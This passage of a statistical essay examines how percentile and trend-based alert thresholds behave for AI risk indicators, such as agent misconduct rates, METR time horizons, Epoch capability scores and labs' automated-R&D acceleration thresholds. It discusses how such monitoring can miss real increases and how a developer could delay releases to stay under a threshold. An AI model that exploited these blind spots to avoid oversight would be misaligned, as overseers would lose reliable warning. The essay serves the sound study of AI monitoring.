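Software will compute a 95th percentile from twenty readings, or even eight, but the resulting threshold can trigger alerts much more or much less often than once in twenty readings. How often alerts occur by chance depends mainly on the number of past readings.

### The rarest possible alert

Suppose that n past readings and one new reading are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 values is equally likely, and that no two are equal. Independent readings from a stationary series are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeable values must share one distribution but need not be independent.

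The new reading is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds the k-th smallest past reading if its rank is k + 1 or higher, and n + 1 − k ranks satisfy this. Therefore

P(new reading exceeds the k-th smallest) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

The probability of such an alert does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If nothing about the agents has changed, the alert is due to chance, so this probability is the rule's false-alarm rate.

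The highest possible threshold based on past readings is the largest of them (k = n), which gives an alert rate of 1/(n + 1). A rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 readings. With 8 readings, or two years of quarterly data, the lowest possible rate is 1/9, or 11%. The insurers' ratio of incidents to usage has only three annual values, so its lowest possible rate is 25%.

According to *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026), thresholds taken from the sorted readings can only produce rates that are multiples of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of readings. With eight readings, the possible rates are 11%, 22%, 33% and so on, so a developer with two years of quarterly data cannot separate an orange level at 10% from a red one at 5%.

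Interpolation can produce a 95th-percentile threshold from too few readings to support a 5% false-alarm rate. For eight readings, the inclusive convention places the 95th percentile at position 7.65, between the seventh and eighth readings. The false-alarm rate is then between 11% and 22%, and about 15% if the true distribution is uniform. Excel's exclusive function returns an error because it places the percentile at position 8.55, beyond the last reading.

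With twenty readings, the inclusive threshold is barely above the nineteenth reading, so its false-alarm rate is about 9%. The exclusive threshold is close to the twentieth reading and gives about 5%. The exclusive convention is therefore the better choice for a short window if the developer wants the rate that the label "95th percentile" implies. The malaria limit, set at the second-largest of five yearly counts, also has a higher false-alarm rate than its label implies. With n = 5 and k = 4, a district where nothing has changed would exceed its "75th percentile" in a third of all weeks rather than a quarter.

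### How far one threshold can miss

These rates are averages over all the windows that chance could have produced, but a developer has only one window. If the past twenty months happened to have few high readings, the threshold is too low and false alarms will be frequent until the window changes.

To see how large this error can be, replace each reading by the share of the true distribution that lies below it. For independent readings without ties, these shares behave like random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(n + 1). For the maximum the calculation is short. The maximum covers at most a share c of the distribution only if all n readings do, so

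P(share covered ≤ c) = cⁿ.

With 20 readings, the maximum covers 95.2% of the distribution on average, but there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it covers less than 95%. There is a 5% chance that it covers less than 86.1%, in which case about one monthly reading in seven would exceed it by chance. There is also a 5% chance that it covers more than 99.7%. A threshold that high would produce a chance alert less than once in thirty years of monthly data, but it would also miss most moderate increases in misconduct.

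*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) examines the same uncertainty in conformal prediction, a method that sets error margins for a model's predictions from the sorted sizes of its past errors. In the paper's example, with 30 past errors and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 28th smallest error. The true coverage, meaning the share of new errors that fall within the threshold, is below 85% with probability about 0.15 and below 80% with probability about 0.04.

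With a rolling window, a threshold that is too low or too high eventually corrects itself. But successive windows of twenty readings have nineteen in common, so the correction can take many months.

Nuclear engineers have argued over a similar weakness. To check that a reactor stays within a technical limit, they can run a simulation many times and compare the highest result with the limit. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that a second set of runs may well produce a higher maximum. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 results each. The probability that a sample has a higher maximum than the one before it is one half, because both are drawn in the same way.

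### Wilks's sample sizes

The number 59 comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 asked how large a sample must be for its extremes to cover a given share of the distribution with a given confidence. For the maximum, the answer follows from the formula above. It covers at least a share P with probability 1 − Pⁿ. Setting this to at least 1 − α and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln α / ln P.

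The developer needs 59 readings to be 95% confident of covering 95% (ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4), and 299 to be equally confident of covering 99%. The table compares these numbers with the smaller numbers of readings that give the right false-alarm rate only on average.

| Percentile | Readings for the right average rate | Readings for 95% confidence | Monthly data for 95% confidence | Quarterly data for 95% confidence |
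|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 4 | 14 | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 90th | 9 | 29 | 2.4 years | 7.3 years |
| 95th | 19 | 59 | 4.9 years | 14.8 years |
| 98th | 49 | 149 | 12.4 years | 37.3 years |
| 99th | 99 | 299 | 24.9 years | 74.8 years |

Of the public indicators described earlier, only the crash reports for automated vehicles have roughly five years of monthly data. Even banks fall slightly short at the 99th percentile, because the worst of 250 trading days covers 99% of the distribution with only 92% confidence.

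Accepting 90% confidence slightly reduces the number of readings needed, to 22 for the 90th percentile, 45 for the 95th and 230 for the 99th (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026, *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*).

Wilks's criterion protects against a threshold that is too low, but the resulting threshold is usually too high. A new reading exceeds the maximum of 59 readings once in 60 times on average, rather than once in 20. This is cautious in a reactor analysis, where it is safer to overestimate the temperature, but in an early-warning system it means fewer alerts, which may not be cautious. A developer can use the second-largest reading instead, but then needs 93 readings for the same confidence. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) describes the same trade-off for measurements of contamination, where moving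 down from the maximum makes the estimate less variable but requires a larger sample.

### When successive readings resemble each other

All the numbers so far assume that each reading adds new information. Monthly rates of misconduct probably resemble those of the month before, because largely the same agents do similar work under the same detectors. Let ρ be the correlation between successive readings, and suppose that it shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further step. The effective size of the sample, the number of independent readings that would determine the mean equally well, is then approximately

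n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

When the correlation between consecutive readings is ρ = 0.6, twenty readings hold about as much information as 20 × 0.4/1.6 = 5 independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this approximation to compare data sets fairly. A series needs 18,000 values at ρ = 0.8 to hold as much information as 3,000 values at ρ = 0.2.

The short formula is exact only for means in large samples. It comes from the variance of a mean, which *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026) uses to define the effective size as n divided by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρⱼ is the correlation between readings j steps apart. If ρⱼ = ρʲ, the sum in brackets is ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives the short formula. For finite samples, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of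 Convergence* (2025) multiplies each ρⱼ by (n − j)/n, which raises the effective size in the example from 5 to 5.5.

The effective sample size for a percentile depends on a different correlation from the one between the readings themselves. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), a paper on checking the output of simulations, derives it from a series of zeros and ones that records which side of the percentile each reading falls on. If the readings are normally distributed with ρ = 0.6, these zeros and ones are less correlated than the readings, and the effective size for the 95th percentile is nearly 10. The figure of 5 is therefore too pessimistic here, but the correlation still removes half the information.

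A developer also doesn't know ρ and has to estimate it. With twenty readings and a true ρ of 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18. An estimate of 0.4 would give an effective sample size of 8.6, and an estimate of 0.8 would give 2.2.

Correlation also makes false alarms cluster. If the threshold is exactly at the true 95th percentile of the normally distributed series, the chance of an exceedance is 2% after an average month and 21% after a month exactly at the threshold. A second alert in a row is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than it seems, and a rule that requires two consecutive exceedances prevents fewer false alarms than it would with independent readings.

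Measuring more often does not necessarily help. Ramos and colleagues work out an extreme case in which readings fall into groups and are practically identical within each group. If a developer takes twenty weekly readings from five agent versions, four from each, and the readings differ only between versions, the maximum of the twenty is the maximum of only five distinct values. The first reading from a sixth version would exceed it with a probability of 1/6, or 17%, instead of 1/21.

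### Ties and zeros

Serious incidents are rare, so most monthly counts are tied at zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties can make a new reading more likely to fall at or below the k-th smallest value than the formula for untied values gives. A rule that raises an alarm only when a reading exceeds the threshold then has a lower false-alarm rate than intended, but a rule that also raises one when a reading equals the threshold can have a much higher rate than intended.

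Suppose incidents occur independently, on average once in ten months. The chance that a month has at least one is 9.5%, and the chance that it has two or more is 0.5%. By chance, 42% of twenty-month windows have at most one month with an incident. The inclusive 95th percentile is then usually 0 or slightly above it, so a single incident triggers red and the false-alarm rate is about 9.5%. In the other 58% of windows, two or more months have incidents and the threshold is at least 1. A single incident then does not trigger red, and the false-alarm rate is at most 0.5%. Neither rate is close to the 5% expected of a 95th percentile threshold.

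Dividing incident counts by the number of agent runs removes many of the ties, but it gives months with few runs the most extreme rates, both high and zero, even if the agents behave the same throughout. One incident in 2,000 runs is a rate of 5 per 10,000, while one in 20,000 is a rate of 0.5 per 10,000. The monthly rates are not exchangeable, because a month with few runs is more likely than others to have the highest rate.

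The developer could instead record the number of agent runs between incidents, with fewer runs being worse. These counts are almost never tied, but each incident provides only one reading. At one incident every ten months, twenty readings would take nearly seventeen years. For very rare events, it is more practical to investigate every incident and use percentiles only for more frequent precursors, such as attempts that the safeguards blocked.

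### Several indicators at once

A dashboard with many indicators will often show an alert somewhere. If ten independent indicators each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one raises an alert in a given month is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The developer should expect six false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at 5%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% for each indicator. By the rank formula, this takes at least 195 readings per indicator, or more than sixteen years of monthly data.

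Requiring two indicators to exceed their thresholds in the same month reduces the chance of a false alarm to 8.6%, and requiring three reduces it to about 1%. Both figures assume that the indicators are independent, which is unlikely when they come from the same agents and detectors. If the indicators are positively correlated, individual indicators produce the same number of false alarms on average, but these tend to occur in the same months. For example, a new detector that finds more violations of every kind could push half the indicators over their thresholds at once, and they would appear to confirm each other despite having a single cause. The two-indicator rule would also suppress the alert for a serious problem that appeared in only one indicator.

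Pál and Makai point out that Wilks's formula for calculating confidence needs a different form when two or more quantities have limits. With two quantities, a sample of 93 readings is enough to cover 95% of cases jointly with 95% confidence, but a sample of 59 is not always enough.

### What the remedies assume

According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, the statistician Herbert Robbins proved that only the sorted values of a sample can provide limits that hold for every distribution. Getting more out of a short history therefore requires either assuming something about the distribution or using information from elsewhere.

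Extreme-value methods make an assumption about the tail. Engineers have long used them for loads that a roof or dam will rarely meet. One common version looks only at readings above some high value u and describes their excess over u by two numbers, a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means more extreme values. If a share s of the readings exceeds u, the threshold with an exceedance rate of q is

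u + (σ/ξ)[(s/q)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(s/q) when ξ is zero.

Suppose a fifth of all monthly rates exceed 6, and the scale is 1. The estimated thresholds for three plausible shapes are:

| Shape ξ | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 12.9 |

Twenty months contain about four readings above 6, far too few to distinguish these shapes. The choice of shape matters moderately at the 95th percentile and greatly at the 99th, where a developer with a short history would most want the method's help. A second version of the method uses only the highest reading of each year, but twenty months contain at most one complete calendar year. In practice, outside information has to narrow the range of shapes. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026), for instance, combines annual maxima with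 constrained prior assumptions about the parameters. Structural engineers can support such assumptions with snow records from many places, but nobody has a comparable collection for agent misconduct.

A company with too few readings can pool them with those of other companies. Five companies with twelve months each have 60 readings, one more than Wilks requires. But pooling works only if the companies' readings are exchangeable. If one company counts more kinds of action as unauthorised and always has the highest rate, it supplies a fifth of the readings and all of the top 5%. It would exceed the pooled threshold in a quarter of its months, while another company's rate could double without an alert. Dividing each company's readings by its own median removes differences in level, but assumes that every company's rate varies by the same proportion around its median. And if a new jailbreak raises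 all five rates in the same month, the 60 readings may contain little more information than twelve.

Voluntary sharing can also bias the sample, because the companies that take part may differ from those that do not. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) studies a medical example. A survey of people who already have dementia over-represents those who live with it for a long time, because those who die sooner are less likely to be alive to be surveyed. McVittie and colleagues simulated such samples and chose their size by the standard approximation to Wilks's result, aiming to cover 80% of the population with 95% confidence. In almost all cases the confidence was far below 95%. Their corrected method reached about 95%, but it requires knowing how the biased sample relates to the population. For AI developers, this would mean knowing how the companies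 that share data differ from the rest.

Bayesian methods combine the readings with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. Pourmohamad and colleagues test a version that needs no prior knowledge of the threshold. It estimates the percentile from all the readings, then repeatedly resamples them to adjust the margin of error until the margin has the desired confidence. With 15 to 30 readings and a target of 90% confidence of covering 90%, its actual confidence stayed near 90%. Wilks's method fell short with fewer than 22 readings, the minimum it needs for this target.

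In the same simulations, less careful Bayesian methods did worse. One model that assumes a particular family of distributions reached only 64% to 69%, against a 90% target, for the 99th percentile of two heavy-tailed distributions. A more flexible model fell to 37% in one case. Even the good results came from independent readings without ties, and the mathematical guarantee for the adjusted method holds only for large samples, so a developer with correlated monthly rates and many zeros can't rely on either yet.

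An informative prior could come from an earlier agent. If that prior counts as much as twelve months of data and the new agent has eight months of its own, the threshold mostly reflects the old agent's behavior. This is reasonable after a small update but risky after a large one, when a good alert matters most.

The most modest remedy is to publish an interval around the threshold. For twenty independent readings, the number below the true 95th percentile follows a binomial distribution. The seventeenth smallest reading has a 98% probability of being at or below that percentile, so it can serve as a lower limit. In the invented series this reading is 6. The readings provide no corresponding upper limit, because even the largest is below the true 95th percentile 36% of the time. The developer can therefore say that the red threshold is probably 6 or more, but not how much more. The interval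 adds no information, but it shows readers that the colour of a single month may mean little.

A developer of indicators can also postpone using percentiles, as *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) does. PRISM, from the AI Integrity Organization in Geneva, has models choose between two options in thousands of scenarios. The choices show which values, kinds of evidence and sources a model favors. Lee defines 27 warning signals, one of which applies when a model chooses security over other values in at least 95% of the scenarios that involve security.

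The cut-offs are based on seven models tested in March 2026. Lee set them where nearly all the models agreed or where a gap separated one model from the rest. Lee calls them starting points and recommends percentile-based thresholds once more models have been evaluated. The rank formula supports waiting for more models. An eighth model from the same population as the first seven would have a one-in-eight chance of setting a new record on any given measure, and reducing that chance to 5% would require at least 19 earlier models. The roughly 397,000 responses measure each model's preferences precisely, but the sample size for judging how much models differ from one another is still seven.

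GPT-5 nano accounts for most of the confirmed signals, with eight across three categories. Lee derived the cut-offs from the same seven models, so it is unsurprising that one of them stands out, and only models tested later can show how often the signals occur elsewhere. A larger set would still not provide a history, because the ranking is across models.

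## Indicators that rise steadily

If an indicator rises every month, its latest reading is always the highest on record, so a percentile rule raises an alert every month. Most capability measures rise steadily like this. A developer's rate of unauthorised actions might too, if its agents gradually took on harder work.

Suppose the rate climbs by exactly 0.1 per 10,000 runs each month, from 4.0 to 5.9 over twenty months, and the next reading is 6.0. The inclusive 95th percentile of the twenty past readings is about 5.8, so the month is red. A month later the reading is 6.1, the threshold is about 5.9, and the month is red again. In a noise-free linear rise, the p-th quantile of the last n readings always equals the value that the series had about (1 − p)n periods ago. The exact lag is

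(1 − p)n + p

periods by the inclusive convention and (1 − p)(n + 1) by the exclusive one, which makes 1.95 and 1.05 months in the example. The threshold follows the series at a fixed distance, so the alert never switches off. The speed of the rise makes no difference. A rate that climbed by 0.001 a month would also stay red for ever.

Noise weakens this effect without removing it. Suppose the readings vary independently and normally around a line that rises by a tenth of a standard deviation per month. A new reading then has about a 17% chance of exceeding the highest of the previous twenty, compared with 5% when there is no trend. If the line falls by the same amount, the chance drops to about 0.2%, and the rule becomes nearly unable to detect a real increase. Trout and colleagues calculated a ratio of incidents to usage that fell by just over 80% in two years. If a monthly version of this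 ratio had fallen at a constant percentage rate, it could have tripled from its latest value without exceeding the 95th percentile of the previous twenty months.

### Series of records

A series that keeps only the best score so far, like AISI's charts, is worse still, because every new record triggers an alert. METR's time horizons show the difference between such a series and the measurements behind it. A model's horizon is the time that skilled people need for tasks which the model completes half the time. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, including these five for models released in 2025:

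| Model | Release | Horizon in minutes | Confidence interval | New record | Doubling time since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 60 | 32–106 | Starting point | – |
| o3 | April | 121 | 74–201 | Yes | 50 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 101 | 58–170 | No | – |
| GPT-5 | August | 214 | 117–480 | Yes | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 320 | 170–729 | Yes | 188 days |

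The last column divides the days between two releases by the number of doublings between their horizons. Three of the four later models exceeded every earlier horizon in the table, so each would have been rated red under a percentile rule. A chart of the best result so far would omit Claude Opus 4, and every later model on it would exceed all the earlier ones. METR fits its trend only to models that set a record, and the wide overlap between the intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4 suggests that measurement noise partly determines which models set one.

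The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a list of record scores on its Capabilities Index. The list begins in September 2024 with 136.6 for o1-mini and continues with 142.7 for o1, 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 147.1 for o3. Every entry is a record, whereas the twentieth in a series of exchangeable readings would have only a one-in-twenty chance of being a record.

Filling in the months between records produces a different oddity. On the site Old/New, Poleg charts the running maximum of METR's horizons, with new observations expected monthly. Under the inclusive convention with a twenty-month window, a new record would be red in its first month, and still red in its second because a single reading at the new level barely moves the 95th percentile. From the third month on, the threshold would equal the record and the level would return to green, so the colour would show only how recently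 a company had released a record model.

### Taking out the trend

Analysts usually transform a trending series before they calculate any percentile, often starting by taking logarithms. METR's time horizons grow by a roughly constant percentage, so each increase in minutes tends to be larger than the one before, while on a logarithmic scale the rise is close to a straight line. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling. But logarithms preserve the order of the readings, so the alert level changes only where interpolation between readings matters.

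Taking differences removes the trend. The analyst subtracts each reading from the next, divides by the time between them and compares the latest rate of increase with earlier rates. The doubling times in METR's table are the inverse of such rates. The horizon doubled in 50 days between the first two records, but at the pace of the next two steps doubling would have taken 137 and then 188 days. A rule based on levels would therefore have triggered three red alerts, even though the rate of increase was falling.

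The apparent slowdown may well be noise. If o3's horizon was really 90 minutes, which is within its interval, rather than 121, the doubling times become 87, 90 and 188 days. An overestimate in one reading makes progress look too fast before that reading and too slow after it. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the difference between two successive readings has twice the error variance of a single reading.

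Residuals from a fitted trend avoid some of this noise, because the trend uses all the readings. The analyst fits a line to the past readings and records how far each one is above or below it. The analyst then extends the line to get an expected value for the new reading, and compares the new residual with the old ones. A line through the four Epoch scores above rises by 15.6 points a year, and the residuals are −0.6, +1.3, −1.2 and +0.5. In another table, Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154.0, which is higher than all four earlier scores but 1.8 points below the extended line. This deviation means little, because Epoch's interval for the model runs from 151.5 to 158.4 and four points are very few for a trend.

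The analyst also fits the line to the old readings, so they tend to lie closer to it than a new reading will, even if the underlying trend has not changed. With twenty equally spaced readings and independent normal noise, a new reading's residual exceeds the 95th percentile of the old residuals about 8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With eight readings, it does so about 13% of the time. Past forecast errors give a fairer comparison. For each past month, the analyst fits the line only to the months before it and records how far the forecast missed.

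Quantile regression fits the threshold directly as a sloping line. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared distances between the line and the readings. Quantile regression for the 95th percentile instead minimises a weighted sum of the distances themselves, with a weight of 0.95 for readings above the line and 0.05 for readings below it. The larger weight pushes the line up until about 5% of all readings are above it. With twenty readings, at most one can be above the line, and the line normally runs through two others. It therefore depends on the few highest readings, much like the maximum in a short window, and a single outlier near the end can tilt it.

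All the repairs that remove the trend make the rule detect unusually fast rises instead of high levels. A steady climb to a dangerous level then raises no alert, so someone still has to monitor the level separately. For example, if the horizon of 320 minutes doubled every 88.6 days, it would reach about 1,600 hours after two years, roughly ten months of full-time work, and a rule based on growth rates would raise no alert in that time.

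### Where the baseline begins

A detrended rule requires a normal rate of increase, which depends on the data the analyst uses. METR's table gives three doubling times for the same indicator. The last two columns below give the doubling times at which progress would be two and five times as fast as each baseline.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
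|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 98 days | 39 days |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 65 days | 26 days |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 44 days | 18 days |

The pace since 2024 is more than twice the baseline pace since 2019, but only 1.5 times the baseline pace since 2023. An alert set at twice the baseline pace would therefore be on or off depending on the starting year. The baseline since 2019 also combines older estimates with new ones, because METR did not re-estimate its earliest models when it revised its tasks.

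A baseline that starts later is more current but contains fewer data points. For example, METR's original report noted that progress might have accelerated in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate was based on only six data points.

Epoch AI's index has the same problem. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and advised caution with scores from before 2023. If an analyst had kept extending the older trend line, new records would have been about 7 points above it after one year and 14 after two, so a single change of pace in 2024 would have kept the alert on. The measured pace also depends on which models are included. Since September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, but models without step-by-step reasoning have advanced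 by only 6.

An analyst can choose between trends by testing how well each one predicts readings it was not fitted to. Epoch AI did this with several kinds of curve on four capability measures. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line through the data since 2023, and across these three, two separate lines predicted best. This supports a break in the trend, though Epoch AI acknowledges elsewhere that its method for detecting acceleration assumes a single breakpoint and that real acceleration may be more gradual.

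Constantly updating the baseline would create the opposite error. If the speed of progress increases by 20% every year, a rule that compares each year with the one before may treat the increase as normal, even though progress after ten years is more than six times as fast as it was at the start.

### Five times the normal speed

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) therefore fixes the baseline period. It proposes a common minimum threshold for automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. The threshold applies when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. The paper uses a rate of progress because nobody has enough experience with automated research to model the harm it might cause.

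They measure capability with the Epoch index, on which scores have risen roughly linearly. If C is the score of a company's n-th frontier model and t its release date, the rate of improvement is

rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁)/(tₙ − tₙ₋₁).

A frontier model here is one that beats all the company's earlier models. The baseline rate r₀ is the slope of a trend line through the company's past scores, from either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. A company has crossed the threshold if

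rₙ/r₀ ≥ 5 and tₙ − tₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months.

For a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's horizon, the same formulas apply to its logarithm.

A company that releases a better model every six weeks could never meet the second condition, however fast it progressed. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow a comparison with the model k releases earlier:

rₙ,ₖ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ)/(tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ),

with the same two conditions. If the rate of improvement never falls, it is enough to check the most recent model that is at least three months old. When progress comes in bursts, an older model can give a higher rate, so an auditor should check several.

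Their worked case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161 on its own version of the index. The previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 61 days old, so they went back to Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days old. For the baseline they used the slope between just two models, Claude 3 Opus at 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138, released 357 days apart:

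r₀ = (138 − 122)/357 × 365 ≈ 16.36 points a year

r = (161 − 145)/134 × 365 ≈ 43.58 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. It is 3.29 if measured from Claude Opus 4.6, without the three-month condition. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, so the scores are not exact. If each could be wrong by a point, the ratio of 2.66 could be between about 2.1 and 3.4, still below the threshold. The baseline matters more, because the same model would have crossed the threshold with a baseline of 8.7 points a year or less. Epoch's figure for the frontier before April 2024 is about 8 points a year, although Anthropic's scores and Epoch's are not directly comparable.

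Release dates are another weak point, because a company can lower its measured rate by delaying a release. A model that gained 30 points in 134 days would just reach five times the baseline rate. Holding it back for another 90 days would reduce the ratio to three. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date on which a model became available inside the company, and they note that auditors may need access to determine that date.

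The formula also doesn't identify the cause of an acceleration. A larger budget for computing power could produce the same acceleration as automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for a similar jump in tests of AI research skills and checking whether the inputs to research have changed. They add that unusually fast progress may justify safety measures whatever its cause, since defences against misuse have less time to adapt. This seems right for an early warning, since the cause can be investigated after the alert.

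### Twice the normal speed

The number five comes from OpenAI's safety framework, which describes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, or two years of baseline progress in one year. If the baseline year brought a ninefold increase in the effective scale of training, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase in a year.

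Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules require the same additional progress if "several months" means three. At twice the baseline rate r₀, a company gains (2r₀ − r₀) × 1 = r₀ more than expected in a year. At five times the baseline rate, it gains (5r₀ − r₀) × 3/12 = r₀ more than expected in three months. They adopt OpenAI's version as the common minimum because triggering it takes more advanced capabilities.

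The equivalence assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018–2024, but METR's doubling times suggest it was faster. If the recent baseline is about twice as fast as the older one, OpenAI's rule requires about twice as much additional progress. The two rules also treat a long, moderate acceleration differently. A company that progressed at four times the baseline for three years would make twelve years of normal progress without reaching OpenAI's fivefold threshold, but would exceed Anthropic's rate throughout.

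*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes further conditions that Anthropic attaches to the threshold. The company compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must be likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

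Measurements in 2026 came close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

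Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result of a review that METR conducted as part of an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

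The baseline is uncertain here as well. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration would be a return to normal. The estimate also depends on which recent models are included. An earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A jump and a faster slope can look alike for several measurements, and outsiders have fewer measurements to distinguish them.

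On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Including expectations addresses a weakness of every rule in this group. A model's score reflects research done before the model existed, so it cannot show how much the model will speed up later research. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this delay in their rule. Waiting for a measured doubling could mean acting after the faster research has happened, but forecasts are harder for others to check. Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration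 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The fivefold rule is less sensitive, since even the upper end of METR's interval is far below five, but anyone with scores and release dates can apply it.

Neither rule uses percentiles of past growth rates, and there is hardly enough data to do so. METR's revised series contains eleven record models, which give ten rates of increase between successive records. Even if the rates were exchangeable, a new one would have a 1/11 (9%) chance of exceeding all ten.

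### The credit gap in banking

Bank supervisors already use departures from trend as a warning signal. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to economic output and its long-run trend. Credit normally grows faster than output as an economy develops, so a high ratio alone is weak evidence of trouble, but a rise far above the trend may indicate a boom that will end in a banking crisis. Under the international banking rules known as Basel III, the gap is a guide for setting the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks accumulate in good times and can use in bad ones. The standard guidance is that the buffer starts when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points and reaches its usual maximum at 10.

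The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If y is the ratio in each quarter and τ its trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalises the trend's distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in its slope, so a large λ gives a smooth trend. Supervisors set λ at 400,000 for the credit gap and recalculate the trend every quarter with the data available at the time.

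Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared these first estimates for the United States with estimates made using later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Most of them came from the trend at the end of the series, where the filter has no later readings to distinguish a temporary boom from a lasting change. A straight-line trend is also less reliable at the end of the series, which is the part an alert always concerns. With twenty readings, its standard error is about twice as large at the last reading as in the middle.

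Quast, who covers 43 countries, finds that 37% of the time, credit first estimated to be above its trend is later found to have been below it, or the reverse. Jylhä and Lof (2022) show that a trend recalculated in this way mechanically lags behind the ratio. Subtracting the trend from the ratio therefore gives something close to the ratio's change over time, and they plot the British gap beside the change in the ratio over sixteen quarters. The elaborate filter may give much the same result as comparing today's ratio with that of four years ago.

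Defenders of the gap reply that a warning signal is good if it was high before crises and low at other times, based only on data available at the time, even if the trend estimate is later revised. By this test, the gap has done well compared with other indicators. This is a good answer for banking, where many countries have had crises against which to test a signal. A measure of AI acceleration has no comparable record, so its supporters cannot yet defend an unstable trend by pointing to successful warnings.

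Forecasts offer a partial remedy. Škrinjarić examines whether extending the credit series with forecasts before applying the filter makes the gap more stable. The filter can then use values on both sides of the latest real reading, as it does in the middle of the series. But if the forecasts wrongly continue a boom, they raise the trend and shrink the gap when the warning matters most.

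## Abrupt changes in models, use and measurement

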